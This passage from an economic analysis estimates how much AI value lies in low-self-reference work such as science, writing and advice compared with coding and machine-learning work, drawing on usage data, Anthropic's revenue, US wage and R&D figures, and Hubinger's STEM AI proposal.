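The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) used a classifier to label the main thing Claude produced in conversations from its chat app and from Cowork, its agent for office work. About 17 per cent of the conversations produced an explanation, 15 per cent a document or report, and 11 per cent guidance. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures exclude Claude Code, so they miss much of the programming people do with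 Claude.

An earlier edition, based on a week in February, put coding at 35 per cent of use (The Decoder, 2026). That edition matched conversations to a list of tasks that people do in different occupations. If somebody asks Claude why a program crashes, the February method can count the conversation as computing, while the June method can count it as an explanation. Some of the difference may also reflect a real change in use, because coding has been moving out of the chat app. The June edition still puts computer and mathematical occupations at roughly 30 per cent of Claude use, although they employ only 4 per cent of American workers.

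ChatGPT users seem to ask for much less programming. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* describes a study of more than 1.5 million messages that 130,000 people sent between May 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 80 per cent of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Only 4.2 per cent of messages were about programming, according to Gizmodo. Writing made up 40 per cent of work-related messages in June 2025, and work-related messages had fallen from 47 to 27 per cent of the total in a year.

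OpenAI has since extended the data to September 2026. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts messages by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, wants something done, or is only expressing a view or feeling. OpenAI (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to want something done when they use ChatGPT at work. The data cover only accounts that individuals manage, not company accounts or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so they probably understate programming by a good deal.

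Science is a small part of general use. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* (2025) reports that in August 2025 scientific tasks made up just over 7 per cent of Claude use and educational tasks more than 12 per cent. Perhaps little of this scientific use is protein or materials design. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) summarises a study of 207,049 research sessions that Anthropic released in November 2026. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of the Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of the Claude Code sessions, although the scientists surveyed thought that ideas and data gathering mattered more to their results. Analysing data often means writing a program, which is step 2 work whatever the data are about. The agents in NatureBench brought computing into science in a similar way, by turning scientific questions into prediction problems.

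### Conversations, tokens and money

Coding's share of the conversations can be very different from its share of the money. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use its models, and long agent sessions use far more than short chats. In the June data on work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many. Imagine an office that asks for nine explanations and one app:

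> app's share of tokens = 3 ÷ (9 × 0.2 + 3) = 62.5 per cent

The app accounts for one conversation in ten but most of the tokens. People also tend to use more expensive models for coding. Anthropic's Opus models are used in 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations.

On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models, which anyone can download, processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

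### How much of the revenue comes from coding?

Anthropic now publishes accounts because it plans to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that its revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), citing a later filing, reports another $16.96 billion in revenue for the third quarter. These figures combine Claude Code with Anthropic's other products, so coding's share has to be estimated.

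The best company figure is from Anthropic, which in February 2026 put Claude Code's annualised revenue, or what it would earn in a year at its current rate, at $2.5 billion (Ghaffary, *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut*). Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter was $4.7 billion, or $18.8 billion at an annual rate (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). Claude Code therefore brought in about 13 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

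鉅亨網's *退訂潮？* (2026) cites an outside tracker's estimate that Claude Code's revenue was running at about $15.1 billion a year on 10 August. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $67.8 billion at an annual rate, so Claude Code's share would have risen to about 22 per cent. This evidence is much weaker because the estimate didn't come from Anthropic.

Neither percentage includes coding in tools from other companies that pay Anthropic for access to Claude. But some people use Claude Code for work that isn't programming. Ghaffary mentions growing a tomato plant and helping to plan the route of a Mars rover. DoNews' *Anthropic报告：Claude Code用户编程智能体使用率翻倍* (2026), an automatically generated summary of an Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, puts changing code at 26 per cent and writing it at 25 per cent. The rest could include running software, which is often step 3 work, as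 well as work unrelated to programming.

Coding as a whole probably earns Anthropic more than Claude Code alone does. Bloomberg named the coding boom as a main reason for Anthropic's second-quarter growth, according to Головне в Україні's *Бум вайб-кодінгу допоміг розробнику Claude збільшити квартальну виручку у 14 разів* (2026), though the figures were preliminary and Anthropic declined to comment on them. Large customers can also affect coding's share. Customers who spend at least $100,000 a year supplied 74 per cent of first-half revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026), and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue over nine months. If one of those five sells a coding tool, its purchases alone could add several percentage points to coding's share.

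OpenAI's figures are harder to check because it plans to delay its own share sale until 2027 and so has not yet had to publish a prospectus. DoNews puts the company's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's.

### What specialised scientific AI earns

Companies that sell specialised AI for science earn far less, at least those that publish accounts. Schrödinger, which sells software for designing molecules, reported revenue of $207.5 million for 2024. Insilico Medicine, which developed the lung drug rentosertib, reported $85.8 million, and Recursion, another drug-discovery company, $58.8 million. Together they earned about $352 million, nearly as much as Anthropic did that year. Even if their combined revenue has grown tenfold since then, their annual revenue would be only about a fifth of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The total also overstates revenue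 from specialised AI, because much of Schrödinger's software does physics calculations without a neural network.

Drug-discovery partnerships often look larger than they are. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced deals in which Eli Lilly and Novartis would pay a total of $82.5 million upfront and up to $2.9 billion later. The later payments depend on drugs reaching agreed milestones, and most drug candidates fail before they reach patients.

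AI materials companies are mostly young and private, and few publish their sales. Periodic Labs, which is building robot laboratories to find new materials, raised $300 million in 2025, but that figure reflects what investors hope it will earn later. A battery maker that uses its own model to design a better electrolyte will report the benefit as battery sales rather than as AI sales.

Weather forecasting may have the best specialised AI of any field in this comparison, yet it brings in little direct revenue because public agencies produce most of the forecasts. ECMWF made its real-time forecast data free to use in October 2025, though it still charges some users for delivery. The American and German weather services also give their data away. Google sells access to some of its forecasts but doesn't report the revenue.

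### More code, but not as much more software

Payments for coding tools may also overstate how much useful software the tools produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but raised releases (published versions of software) by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

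One likely reason is that people still have to decide what to build and check what they get. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees work with interactively were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Some of the extra activity was useful, since the company also closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts, but these results come from a company that sells the agents.

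Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, because a program written for one office may never appear on a download site. But if growth in value has been closer to growth in releases than to growth in activity, counting lines of code or agent sessions will overstate the importance of the middle of the scale.

Most software companies still spend much less on coding agents than on programmers. Jellyfish, which sells software for managing development teams, found that its customers' spending on these agents had risen tenfold since the start of 2026 but was still about 2 per cent of their development costs (Inc. Russia, 2026).

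### Sorting the figures by self-reference

In the table, coding and other technical work falls under steps 2 to 4, and most other work falls under steps 0 and 1. No source reports how much of the coding was for AI systems, so step 4 has no column of its own.

| What was counted | Steps 0–1, at most | Steps 2–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chat and Cowork conversations, spring 2026, by output | About five-sixths | About a sixth |
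| Claude conversations, February 2026, by task | 65% | 35% |
| ChatGPT messages from individual accounts, 2024–25, by topic | About 96% | About 4% |
| Anthropic's revenue, August 2026, from an outside estimate for Claude Code | About 78% | About 22%, probably more |

The figures for steps 0 and 1 are upper limits because some of the explanations counted there may be about computers. For example, explaining well why a router keeps failing is step 3 work. The other column certainly includes some step 4 work. Anthropic found that AI agent design was one of the Claude Code uses that grew most at weekends, so people even do it as a hobby.

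Most of the work at the low end is everyday writing and advice rather than work on weather, proteins, materials or theorems. Explanations, documents and guidance make up 43 per cent of the Claude conversations in the June data, more than twice the share of code. Writing a letter to a landlord, providing a recipe, summarising a meeting and answering a customer's question about a refund policy are all step 0 tasks. If the AI issues the refund through a fixed form, the task moves to step 1, and it reaches step 3 only if the AI has to work out why the form has stopped working. Some office work is closer to programming. Writing a database query requires an understanding of programs, and 82 per cent of the conversations that produced one were for work.

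This suggests that useful work can have low self-reference. It is less encouraging for someone who wants an AI that has no model of people either, as Kumar and Garrabrant did. Writing letters, giving advice and serving customers all require understanding what people want and how they will react. Hubinger's STEM AI could do very little of this work, even though almost none of it is about computers.

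### What revenue can't show

Revenue measures what buyers pay for models' current abilities. If models become good at running laboratories next year, 2026 revenue will not have reflected the value of that ability. Coding's share of revenue could also fall. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation, which might explain why revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter.

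The price of AI can also fall while its value to customers rises. The price of processing text with AI has fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. A translator's customers may therefore get ten times as many pages translated while the AI company earns less from the work.

Sales figures leave out free goods. A farmer who brings in the hay before a storm because of a free forecast may save thousands of pounds, but none of that counts as AI revenue. The same is true of much ordinary chatbot use. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) used choice experiments to estimate how much people would need to be paid to give up generative AI. They found that American users gained at least $97 billion in 2024 beyond what they paid, about 250 times Anthropic's revenue that year. Forecasts and household advice are mostly at steps 0 and 1, so sales figures probably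 understate the value of AI at those steps.

They also understate the high end, because AI developers don't bill themselves for using their own models. According to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026), Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly staff costs for the first time in April 2026, not counting pay in shares. That use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Some of it was for sales and office work, but it also included running experiments, preparing training data and testing new models, which is mostly step 4 work. This work doesn't appear in Anthropic's revenue until customers pay for the resulting models.

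## How much value could the fields at the low end capture?

Hubinger thought that if an AI confined to science, engineering and mathematics (STEM AI) solved problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology, it could cure major illnesses and bring economic gains that "could easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI". But he called its narrowness one of its biggest sticking points, because people want advanced AI for many jobs outside science.

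Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett take nearly the opposite view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They think most of the value will come from automating ordinary work. They were answering the heads of several AI companies, who expected AI to benefit people mainly by speeding up research and development (R&D).

Their main evidence is historical. American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. Roughly half of that came from giving workers more equipment. Private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points, and public R&D probably about the same:

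> share of productivity growth due to R&D = (0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 1.9 = 21 per cent

Better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods explain much of the rest. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more to gain from automating labour in general.

Erdil and Barnett also think that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that reasoning, writing and coding would be enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and only one of those six was among the five most important. Following safety procedures when handling toxic materials ranked first. They expect that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will already be able to do most other jobs.

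The two views conflict less than they seem to. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. Hubinger was describing what scientific AI could achieve, not what companies would buy first. Most of the ordinary work Erdil and Barnett have in mind is not about computers. Their argument is therefore a reason to doubt the value of an AI that can only do science, but a much weaker reason to doubt the value of an AI that knows little about AI.

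### Measured by wages

One rough measure of a field's value is its *wage bill*, the total pay of the people who work in it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives American figures for May 2025:

> wage bill for all jobs = 155,495,730 jobs × $69,770 average pay = $10.85 trillion

The same multiplication gives the wage bill for each occupation. The first three rows are whole groups, and some later rows are parts of them.

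| Occupation | Jobs | Average pay | Wage bill | Share of all pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computing and mathematical jobs | 5,260,110 | $120,080 | $632 billion | 5.8% |
| All architecture and engineering jobs | 2,617,130 | $106,830 | $280 billion | 2.6% |
| All life, physical and social science jobs | 1,473,260 | $94,600 | $139 billion | 1.3% |
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $250 billion | 2.3% |
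| Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | $25 billion | 0.2% |
| Medical scientists | 172,340 | $116,840 | $20 billion | 0.2% |
| Chemists and materials scientists | 91,250 | $102,840 | $9.4 billion | 0.09% |
| Biochemists and biophysicists | 33,830 | $129,840 | $4.4 billion | 0.04% |
| Materials engineers | 22,770 | $120,250 | $2.7 billion | 0.03% |
| Atmospheric and space scientists | 10,000 | $106,110 | $1.1 billion | 0.01% |
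| Mathematicians | 2,030 | $129,260 | $0.3 billion | 0.002% |

The last six rows most closely match the low-end fields and total $38 billion, or 0.35 per cent of all pay. Software developers earn more than six times as much. Most pure mathematicians work at universities and aren't in the last row, but adding every American mathematics lecturer would raise the total by only about $4 billion.

Counting every scientist and engineer in the country gives an upper estimate of $419 billion, or 3.9 per cent. This is too high because it includes economists, architects and people who design computer hardware, but it is still less than the pay of computing workers.

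Wages show how much existing labour an AI could replace, but they are a poor guide to the value of a discovery or of weather forecasting. A cure for a disease may come from a laboratory with 50 employees, and a small staff of forecasters serves the whole population.

### Measured by research spending

Research budgets show how much companies and governments are willing to pay for new knowledge, including the cost of laboratories and trials. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, estimates in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* that US spending rose further, to $993 billion, in 2024. Companies did most of the work, spending $722 billion in 2023 according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*.

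An earlier breakdown by industry from NCSES covers $602.5 billion of company R&D in 2021:

> information, including software publishing = 25% × $602.5 billion = $151 billion
>
> chemicals, including medicines = 18% × $602.5 billion = $108 billion

The low end does much better on this measure. Chemical and drug companies spent about 70 cents on R&D for every dollar that information companies spent. The gap has probably widened since 2021, because AI companies have raised their spending so much.

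These industries don't match the six fields exactly. Chemical companies also make paint and fertiliser, while some materials research takes place at companies that make cars or aircraft. A low estimate could count only the chemical industry, and only its research. *Development*, which includes clinical trials and prototypes, makes up most of R&D. In 2023 basic research was 15 per cent of the American total and applied research 19 per cent, or 34 per cent together. A high estimate could count everything outside the information industry, which is again too generous because it includes the companies that make chips. R&D as a whole was 3.4 per cent of American output in 2022. If the rest of R&D divides up in the same way as company R&D:

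> low estimate = 3.4% × 18% × 34% = 0.2 per cent of output
>
> high estimate = 3.4% × 75% = 2.6 per cent of output

### Measured by benefit to society

A budget counts a failed drug and a successful one equally if they cost the same. To estimate what research achieves, we can return to Erdil and Barnett's figure that R&D supplies 21 per cent of productivity growth. Suppose each industry's share of that growth matches its share of R&D spending. The chemical industry then gives a low estimate and everything outside the information industry a high one:

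> low estimate = 21% × 18% = 4 per cent of productivity growth
>
> high estimate = 21% × 75% = 16 per cent of productivity growth

Productivity statistics leave out much of the benefit people get from weather forecasts and medicine. In *300 Billion Served*, Lazo, Morss and Demuth (2009) used a household survey to estimate that Americans valued their weather forecasts at $31.5 billion a year. That is about six times what the forecasts cost to produce and about 30 times the current combined earnings of atmospheric scientists. But people already get most of this benefit. If AI made forecasts 10 per cent more valuable, the gain would be about $3 billion a year.

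Health is worth far more. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, estimated that permanently reducing American cancer deaths by 1 per cent would be worth about $500 billion to people alive then and later. On that basis, a 10 per cent reduction would be worth $5 trillion, or $250 billion a year over 20 years, which is as much as all American software developers earn. These figures measure how much people value longer lives, and drug companies would capture only a small part of that value.

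In a study for NIST, the US standards agency, RTI International (2018) estimated that better shared data, models and tools for materials could be worth $123 billion to $270 billion a year. Like the cancer figure, this is the value of success and doesn't show how likely AI is to achieve it.

The table puts the three calculations side by side.

| Measure | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
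| Share of American pay | 0.35% | 3.9% |
| R&D spending as a share of American output | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Share of American productivity growth | 4% | 16% |

Measured by current spending, the low-end scientific fields are at most a few per cent of the economy. They look several times larger when measured by their contribution to growth, and larger still if we count the value of living longer. Hubinger's claim is therefore plausible for a country that cares about health and future growth, but not for a company that wants to replace as much paid labour as possible. A commenter on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected along these lines that an AI that cured cancer would be worth far more to humanity than its economic value.

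### Trials, factories and other slow steps

A drug earns nothing until trials have shown that it works, a regulator has approved it and a factory can make it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) offers a way to calculate how much these steps limit the gain from AI.

In his main example, a third of a laboratory's spending goes on machines and other things besides labour. Suppose AI made everything in that third infinitely productive. If the tasks follow one another, a third of the time disappears, so the work goes 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the money it saves to the remaining tasks, which speeds them up by another factor of 1.5:

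> total speed-up = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

So even unlimited machine intelligence only slightly more than doubles the pace of research. In practice, much of that third goes to buildings, microscopes and materials, which better software can't replace. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, the speed-up falls to a factor of 1.44.

AI can also take over tasks that people do now, and this matters more than how well it does them. In the same example, research could go at most 4 times as fast with a quarter of the human tasks automated, and at most 225 times as fast with 90 per cent automated. Jones therefore thinks that pure mathematics and software design, which are nearly all thinking, could speed up enormously, while drug development and particle physics may speed up only modestly because they depend on experiments. He points out that AlphaFold hugely improved the prediction of protein shapes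 but didn't speed up drug design as a whole very much.

This limits how much value the fields at the low end could capture. Mathematics could speed up the most, but it has the smallest wage bill in the table, and few theorems have any direct economic use. Medicine could offer the most value, but it depends heavily on trials. Materials also have to be tested and manufactured. Weather forecasts avoid most of these delays because they are useful the day they are made, but existing forecasts already provide much of their value.

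Jones's calculation may be too pessimistic about medicine, because it treats the remaining steps as fixed. Better-designed drugs could reduce the number of trials a company needs. Suppose 1 in 10 drug candidates succeeds and testing each one costs $100 million (invented figures). A company then spends $1 billion on testing for every successful drug. If AI design raised the success rate to 2 in 10, the company would spend $500 million, although each trial would take as long as before. Larger trials of drugs such as rentosertib should help show whether AI design raises the success rate.

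The strength of the bottlenecks is also uncertain. Jones bases his example on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found that weak members of a research team hold back strong ones. That finding may not hold for people working with machines. But Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

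The slowest industries also limit how much faster discovery can raise output, because they hold back the others. Jones and Tonetti (a different Jones) built a model in which AI gradually automates both ordinary work and research. In their February 2026 draft, output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the extra growth, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They assume that past trends continue, so their estimates would be too low if AI automated work much faster than earlier machines did.

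Small accelerations can be valuable if they last. Benjamin Jones considers a rise in growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, a speed-up by a factor of about 1.44. After 150 years, people would be about 50 times as rich as today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

### Who gets the benefit

Most of the benefit of research goes to people who didn't pay for it. A company that discovers a better battery material can patent it, but its rivals learn from the patent and its customers usually pay less than the battery is worth to them. Erdil and Barnett conclude that companies therefore have less reason to use AI for research than the total benefit would justify.

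A country keeps more of the benefit, since many of those rivals and customers are its own citizens. With R&D of $937 billion at 3.4 per cent of output, the American economy is worth about $27.6 trillion a year, and R&D raises its productivity by about 0.4 per cent a year:

> extra output from one year's R&D = 0.4% × $27.6 trillion = $110 billion a year

The gain of $110 billion a year is much less than the $937 billion cost, but it continues in later years. If we treat it as permanent and discount future income by 5 per cent a year, it is worth $110 billion ÷ 0.05 = $2.2 trillion. That is about 2.3 times the cost, without counting any benefit to health or to other countries.

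A developer deciding which AI to build will therefore value the low-end fields less than its government should. Governments already partly correct for this by paying for research. They fund weather services that give away their forecasts, and the American government funds 40 per cent of the country's basic research.

### The rest of the economy

The fields at the low end could capture much more value if they include ordinary work. Workers in computing, engineering and science together receive less than 10 per cent of American pay. The three largest occupations are home health and personal care aides, retail salespeople, and fast-food and counter workers, with about 12 million jobs between them. Registered nurses earn about $345 billion a year in total, more than software developers do.

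Almost none of this work is about computers. If self-reference were the only concern, an AI that knew very little about AI could in principle do most of the work in the economy, though much of it would also need a capable robot. But most of these jobs involve understanding people, which the 0 to 4 scale doesn't measure. Anyone who shares Kumar and Garrabrant's worry would have to exclude those jobs, which leaves the few per cent in the table above.

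Automating ordinary work may also require an AI to know about computers, depending on how companies do it. Erdil and Barnett advise AI companies to work on agents that can browse the web and operate commercial software. An agent that does a clerk's job through an ordinary desktop has to deal with passwords, permissions and programs that stop responding. Fixed forms, like the one for refunds, would avoid most of these problems. An insurance company that handles thousands of similar claims would probably find such forms worth building, but they would make less sense for the work of an assistant who does something different every day.

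### The value of better machine learning

Machine-learning engineering has a small wage bill compared with its importance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't count it separately, but puts total pay at about $6 billion for computer and information research scientists and $33 billion for data scientists. Much of the field's value comes from improving the tools that other fields use, as AlphaEvolve did for materials research.

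Jones's model can be used to estimate how much a low-end field would lose if AI stopped helping to build its tools. Suppose a materials company's networks become 20 per cent more productive each year when people build them, and 40 per cent when AI does (invented figures). After five years, the networks are 2.5 times as productive in the first case and 5.4 times in the second. With bottlenecks of the same strength as before:

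> speed-up of research = 1 ÷ (1 − s × (1 − 1 ÷ √improvement))²

Here s is the networks' share of research spending. If s is a third, research goes 1.30 times as fast with the human-built networks and 1.52 times as fast with the AI-built ones. The AI-built networks are more than twice as good, but they make the company's research only about 17 per cent faster because most of the work happens in the laboratory. The loss from using human-built networks would be larger in weather forecasting, where the network does nearly all the central work.

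This example leaves out the possibility that AI research speeds itself up. If that speedup continued long enough, the high end could become more valuable than everything else, because it would determine how good AI was in every field.

Erdil and Barnett doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research would continue for long. They think it would be about as likely as not on a fixed stock of computers if the research needed only researchers' effort, but researchers also need computing power for experiments. If ideas could replace experiments no more easily than machines replace workers in American manufacturing, the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient. This is only an analogy, because Epoch AI has no good estimate of how easily ideas and experiments can replace each other in AI research.

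According to the forum reply, automated AI research will more likely than not matter most. The reply argues that AI companies will automate their own research early because researchers are expensive, few laws restrict the work, and the companies have detailed records of how people do it. Failures also do less harm in research than in surgery, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. The reply adds a second feedback loop that Erdil and Barnett don't discuss, in which AI improves chip technology and so increases the supply of computing power.

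Since then, AI has taken over much more of the engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI, which supports the reply's prediction that this work would come early. Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote two papers, and both were rejected, which suggests that engineering was not the only bottleneck. The value of the high end depends mainly on whether AI can also learn to choose good research ideas, and nobody can estimate that value with any confidence yet.

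### What giving up the high end would cost

A developer that refused to build AI for software, security and machine learning would lose one of the largest known sources of AI revenue. Its staff would also lose the help they get from AI, so its models would probably improve more slowly than its rivals'. Hubinger asks whether a team that is ahead could adopt each safety proposal without losing its lead. For STEM AI, he thought the answer would depend on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with subjects such as language.

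The value that a developer could capture with only specialised models now seems to vary by field. Specialised weather networks already produce the best forecasts, so a developer that made nothing else would give up little accuracy. Specialised theorem provers would have to compete with general-purpose models. Their developer might need to spend a great deal to catch up, and few customers pay for theorems.

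A country's losses would be partly strategic. According to the forum reply, automating research in AI, chip design, cybersecurity and military technology would add more to national power than automating ordinary work, even if the latter added more to the economy. A government could buy a weather network from abroad without much risk, but it would be far more reluctant to depend on a rival for the AI that finds vulnerabilities in its power grid. Defending the grid without AI would be difficult if attackers had it.

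A country could also give up only part of the high end. It could let people do the machine-learning engineering, limit AI to tasks such as speeding up code against a fixed test, and still use the resulting networks in medicine and weather forecasting. It would then lose the extra value of AI engineering over human engineering, as in the materials example, rather than the whole value of machine learning. That loss will grow if AI becomes much better than people at the work. The arrangement would be hard to maintain if other countries didn't adopt it.

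STEM AI also couldn't help with *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, because it doesn't model people. None of Hubinger's 10 other proposals has this limitation. He feared that STEM AI could even reduce safety by producing technology, such as much faster computers, that made powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

An AI that knew about people but not about AI would have a similar problem, because testing and correcting language models is step 4 work. Hubinger saw two possible ways around the limitation. People could use the wealth and power from STEM AI to support a large effort to align other kinds of AI, or the STEM AI could work on technologies that might help, such as simulating a human brain on a computer. He was unsure whether the second was feasible.

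He may have been too strict in ruling out all alignment work. Some of it is mathematics, such as proving that a learning method has a certain property, and a theorem prover could work on that without any information about what the result was for. People would still have to decide which theorems were worth proving and check that the real AI system met the theorem's assumptions.
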